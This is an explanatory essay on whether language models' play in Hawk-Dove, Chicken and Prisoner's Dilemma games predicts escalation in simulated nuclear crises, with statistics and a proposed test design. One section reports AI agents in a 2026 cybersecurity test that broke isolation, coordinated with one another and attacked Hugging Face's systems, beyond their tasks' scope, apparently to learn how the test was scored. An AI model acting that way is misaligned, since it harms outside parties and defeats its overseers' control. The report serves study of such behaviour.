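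In the second game, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, and cleaning earns nothing directly. The single Claude agent kept cleaning even after it noticed that another agent never did.

Picking apples freely and cleaning the river could both be best replies to selfish companions. An agent that leaves apples on the trees gains almost nothing, because it can't save the orchard from four others. But one cleaner can keep the river productive, just as one driver can clear a snowdrift. Guo and colleagues describe the cleaning as costly to Claude because it earned far less than in a team of five Claudes. It was a sacrifice only if Claude would have earned more in the same mixed team by no longer cleaning.

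A Schelling diagram, which Guo and colleagues used to check the incentives in both games, can help show which kind of game the agents are playing. It plots the average return from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. If cooperating earns more when no other agent cooperates, the game resembles Snowdrift. If defecting earns more however many others cooperate, it resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter needs to know this before treating restraint as evidence of a peaceful disposition.

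### Harm without a contest

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions that went against the goals of their tasks. Researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR judged that they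 seemed mainly to want to understand how it was scored. This judgement is tentative, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents in the attack cooperated closely, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They weren't competing with Hugging Face or each other for a prize that only one side could have. A Hawk-Dove test measures how an agent treats a rival that wants the same thing, so a low Hawk rate would not show that an agent is unlikely to cause this kind of harm.

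## Whether Hawk play predicts escalation

People who measure a model's Hawk rate usually hope to learn how the model would behave in a more serious conflict. They expect a model that often plays Hawk to escalate sooner or further in a crisis than other models would. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test's scores forecast behaviour in another setting.

The Hawk rate would be a good predictor of escalation if the models that played Hawk most often in games of Chicken were also the ones that escalated furthest in simulated crises. This could be true even if every model gave way in most games and escalated in most crises.

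### Strategic fingerprints

The argument that models carry a style from one conflict to another starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated game, in which language models played each other and a range of simple programs. The prompt stated the fixed probability that the match would end after each round. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. The table shows how often they cooperated.

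| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
| Newer models, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
| Mainly language models | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

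(The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and, in the last tournament only, Claude 3 Haiku.)

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, across two generations of models. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and called this profile the model's "strategic fingerprint". Gemini was more likely to exploit cooperative opponents and to retaliate, while Claude was the most likely to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it.

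Payne later ran simulated nuclear crises with a newer generation of models from the same three companies. He reports "striking parallels" with the personalities that the earlier models showed in the tournaments. If a model family's style persists across generations, and from a payoff table to a simulated nuclear crisis, a simple game might well capture part of it.

The evidence for these parallels is thin. The claim is one sentence in the paper's review of earlier work, and no measure of similarity supports it. Payne was an author of both studies, and no independent judge unaware of the tournament results seems to have assessed the crisis games. With only three companies, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six.

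The parallels also hold better for some models than for others. GPT-5.2's restraint in crises without a deadline resembles the trusting play of OpenAI's earlier models, and opponents exploited both. The parallel is weaker for Claude, which the tournament paper's abstract calls "the most forgiving reciprocator" but Payne calls "a calculating hawk" in the crises. His later summary of the tournaments describes Claude as a flexible and sophisticated strategist, which makes the two results look more alike than the original description does.

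A forecast based on the tournaments would have picked the wrong model as the one most affected by time pressure in the crises. In the tournaments, Gemini almost stopped cooperating when another round was unlikely, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating. In the crises, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline.

Even a convincing parallel wouldn't show that Hawk play predicts escalation, because the tournaments didn't use Chicken. A model that always retaliates would look sensible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to defection, but reckless in Chicken.

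### From one game to another

Cobben and colleagues tested the same models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, using stories about AI risks. They remark that models that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma also show "some tendency" to defect in Chicken, and suggest that models differ in how they weigh their own outcomes against everyone's.

Their published scores allow a rough check. Across the 15 models, the correlation between utilitarian accuracy in the two games is about 0.49. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

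Most of the correlation comes from three models, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of Qwen3, which scored poorly in both games. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.11. Dropping models after seeing their results isn't fair, but it shows how little the other 12 contribute. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, scored 8% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 87% in Chicken. The same model also wrote the stories for both games in the same format, so part of the correlation may reflect how models respond to that format.

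There is better evidence that a model's tendencies carry over from one game to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models personas with specified preferences, then estimated from their choices how much weight they put on factors such as material payoffs and inequality. Estimates from one game generally matched estimates from another more closely than they matched the instructions, so when a model departed from its instructions, it tended to do so in similar ways across games. This supports the idea of a stable disposition, but it is only evidence of transfer between games, which have much more in common with each other than with a crisis.

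### Giving way in stories and escalating in crises

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were the two models tested in both the Chicken stories and Payne's nuclear crises. Each scored 91% in Chicken, but neither ever chose a concession in the crises. The third crisis model, Claude Sonnet 4, wasn't in the Chicken test, but two later Claude models scored about as well on that test.

The two settings reward different behaviour, so these results don't necessarily conflict. A clash is the worst outcome in a Chicken story, whereas the scoring in Payne's game penalizes concessions rather than casualties. A model could therefore reasonably swerve in the first and escalate in the second.

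A concession on Payne's ladder isn't equivalent to Dove either. The closest option is probably the return to pre-crisis positions, which the models did sometimes choose. Unlike the Chicken stories, the crises also gave the models a history with their opponent and, in some scenarios, a last chance to avoid defeat.

The comparison shows that a low Hawk rate does not guarantee restraint when the incentives change, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the Hawk rate can rank models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same Chicken score, so that score couldn't have predicted any difference between them. Nine of the 15 models scored between 87% and 92%, and a test that gives most models nearly the same result will be a poor predictor even if their dispositions differ.

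A model's behaviour can also vary more between settings than models vary from each other. GPT-5.2's rate of tactical nuclear use differed far more between crises with and without a deadline than the three models' overall rates differed from each other. Knowing whether a crisis had a deadline would therefore be more useful for forecasting GPT-5.2's behaviour than knowing how it compared with the other two models.

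The language of the prompt may matter as much. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were most likely to follow an "always defect" strategy in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In English and Chinese, they more often repeated a move that had worked and changed one that hadn't. The paper concludes that language had a stronger effect than the choice of model, partly because the languages came in a similar order for every model. That consistency doesn't establish which effect is larger, and the models could also rank in the same order in every language. But a behavioural profile measured in English needs checking before anyone uses it to predict how an agent will behave in Arabic.

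### The missing correlation

The claim that Hawk play predicts escalation appears to be untested. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured the same model versions in both a matrix game and a wargame or agentic task, and reported the correlation.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether Hawk play predicts escalation, because it tests eight models on matrix games, including Chicken, and then on three further levels of tasks. But its scores don't measure how often a model plays Hawk. A program that always defects scores 58 in Chicken, whereas it would score either 0 or 100 if the score counted Hawk choices. Grok 4.1 has the highest behaviour score of the eight models in that game, at 92, although the related Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the most hawkish models in the stories by Cobben and colleagues. A correlation between scores on different levels might show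 only that more capable models do better at everything.

### Whether games predict what people do

Economists have studied the same problem in people, though mainly for generosity and trust rather than conflict. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, invited 363 people to the London School of Economics (LSE) for three sessions in one week. In the second session, the participants played seven games about sharing money, trusting a stranger and contributing to a common fund. As they left the third session with £30 in cash, a research assistant made one of five staged requests to each of them. The request was for help with some boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to one of two charities or the lab.

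Decisions in the games barely predicted how people behaved in the staged situations. Of 48 correlations between the two, one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. According to *Carrying firewood*, LSE's summary of the version published later, one of 40 correlations was significant, and none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the experiment could easily have missed weak relationships, but strong ones are unlikely.

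Decisions in one game did predict decisions in others. About two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, and some were above 0.4. But this consistency didn't carry over to behaviour outside the lab. Similarly, a language model's defection in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken might not predict how it behaves outside those games.

Other studies have had somewhat better results. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites a review in which 39.7% of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

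Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to build a game that would predict better. They started with the standard dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money with a passive second player, and changed it in steps to make it more like giving to charity on the street. Later, they had an assistant ask the same participants for a donation in a university square. The study included 440 people, some of them in control groups that played none of the games.

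| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Split €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Split €5 with a charity | 0.18 |
| Same, but participants first earned the money | 0.58 |
| Same, but participants gave the money to a collector in person | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 is high for two separate decisions, but by that stage the game and the street collection were almost the same task. In both, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a medical or humanitarian charity, in nearly the same words. Making the game more realistic helped it predict donations to the street collection but not generosity in general, since it became no better at predicting whether participants followed up an email about volunteering.

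By analogy, a matrix game would better predict a model's behaviour in a nuclear wargame if the two games had the same roles, deadline and rules for winning. But the matrix game might then not predict how the model behaves when it competes with another agent for a server.

The figures for people are a reason for caution, but they can't be used to estimate how well Hawk play predicts escalation in language models. Models may differ from each other more than people do, and differences as large as those between the Granite models in Chicken could produce strong correlations if they persisted in other settings. But models are also very sensitive to wording, which could make their behaviour less consistent than a person's.

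### How to test the prediction

An adequate test would have to measure Hawk play and escalation in exactly the same models, with the same temperature and amount of reasoning. Researchers should take the two measurements close together in time, because providers withdraw models. By the time Cobben and colleagues repeated their benchmark, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were no longer available.

For the matrix game, researchers could keep C at 10 and set V to 2, 4, 6 and 8, which would give baseline Hawk rates of 20% to 80%. Varying the prize would show differences between models that all play Dove when a fight is ruinous. It would also provide two possible predictors of escalation for each model, its average Hawk rate and how much that rate rises with V/C. A model that plays Hawk half the time whatever the prize may well behave differently in a crisis from one whose Hawk rate rises from 20%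 to 80%, even if their averages are the same.

Researchers should test each payoff matrix with both neutral action labels, such as "Circle" and "Square", and loaded ones, such as "attack" and "withdraw". If Hawk play predicts escalation only with the loaded labels, the models may be reacting to vocabulary that the game shares with the crisis scenario. Hawk play that predicts escalation with neutral labels would be much better evidence of a general disposition.

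The crisis part needs a ladder of actions from negotiation to all-out war and several scenarios with and without deadlines. Every model should face the same scripted opponents, because otherwise a model might seem peaceful only because its opponents were. In some scenarios, all-out war should be the worst result for both sides, as in Chicken, and a settlement should leave both better off than fighting. The researchers should score only the actions that models choose, not accidental escalation.

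Researchers also need to check that the models understand the situation. In the simulated AI development race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models could recall the rules and still lose track of the state of the game, and presenting the same game in an equivalent way could change their later actions. A model that mistakes a lead for a deficit may escalate for reasons unrelated to its Hawk rate.

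Finally, the researchers should commit to one forecast before running any crises. Four prizes, two wordings and three ways of scoring escalation give 24 possible correlations, and about one of them would be significant at the 5% level even if Hawk play were unrelated to escalation. The researchers could predict, for example, that the average Hawk rate with neutral labels will correlate positively with the average level of action in crises without a deadline.

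The forecast should also have to beat simpler alternatives, such as the model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma or its answer to a single question about a crisis. To test this, researchers could adapt the method in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits a model of behaviour to one set of descriptions of a task and tests how well it predicts choices under another. They could estimate the relationship between Hawk rates and escalation using all but one model family, then predict the crisis behaviour of the remaining family.

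### How many models a test needs

Suppose the test includes 15 models and finds a correlation of 0.5. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty starts by transforming the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which is 0.549 when r is 0.5. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.289 for 15. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.017 to 1.115. Converted back to correlations, this is −0.02 to 0.81. An apparently respectable result would therefore not rule out that Hawk play predicts nothing.

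The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. They often share training data and methods, so five GPT models provide less information than five models from different developers. The 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested came from seven families. The table shows the interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 for different numbers of independent models.

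| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The 15 models come from seven families, so they probably count as between seven and 15 independent models. Counting each family only once would be too pessimistic, because models in the same family can behave very differently, as the Granite models do.

If the true correlation between Hawk play and escalation is 0.5, a test needs about 30 independent models for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it is 0.14, the average correlation between people's behaviour in games and in the field, the test needs about 400. There may not be that many independently trained models capable of playing a crisis game.

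Collecting more replies from each model makes its scores more reliable, although it doesn't increase the number of models. Unreliable scores make the correlation between two tests look weaker than it is. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means that a score contains no random error. If the true correlation were 0.7, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for the Hawk rate and 0.6 for the crisis score, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.48 on average. A crisis score based on one or two games per model could be much less reliable than 0.6.

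Even a well-established correlation of 0.5 between Hawk play and escalation would be of limited use in judging a single model. It would reduce the typical error in forecasting that model's escalation by only about 13%, compared with guessing the average for all models.

Researchers could get around the shortage of models by training copies of one model to play Hawk more or less often in neutral matrices, then putting every copy through the same crises. If the more hawkish copies escalated further, that would be direct evidence that whatever the training changed also affects behaviour in a crisis. Researchers would also need a comparison group of copies given the same amount of training on an unrelated choice, because any additional training might change a model's behaviour.
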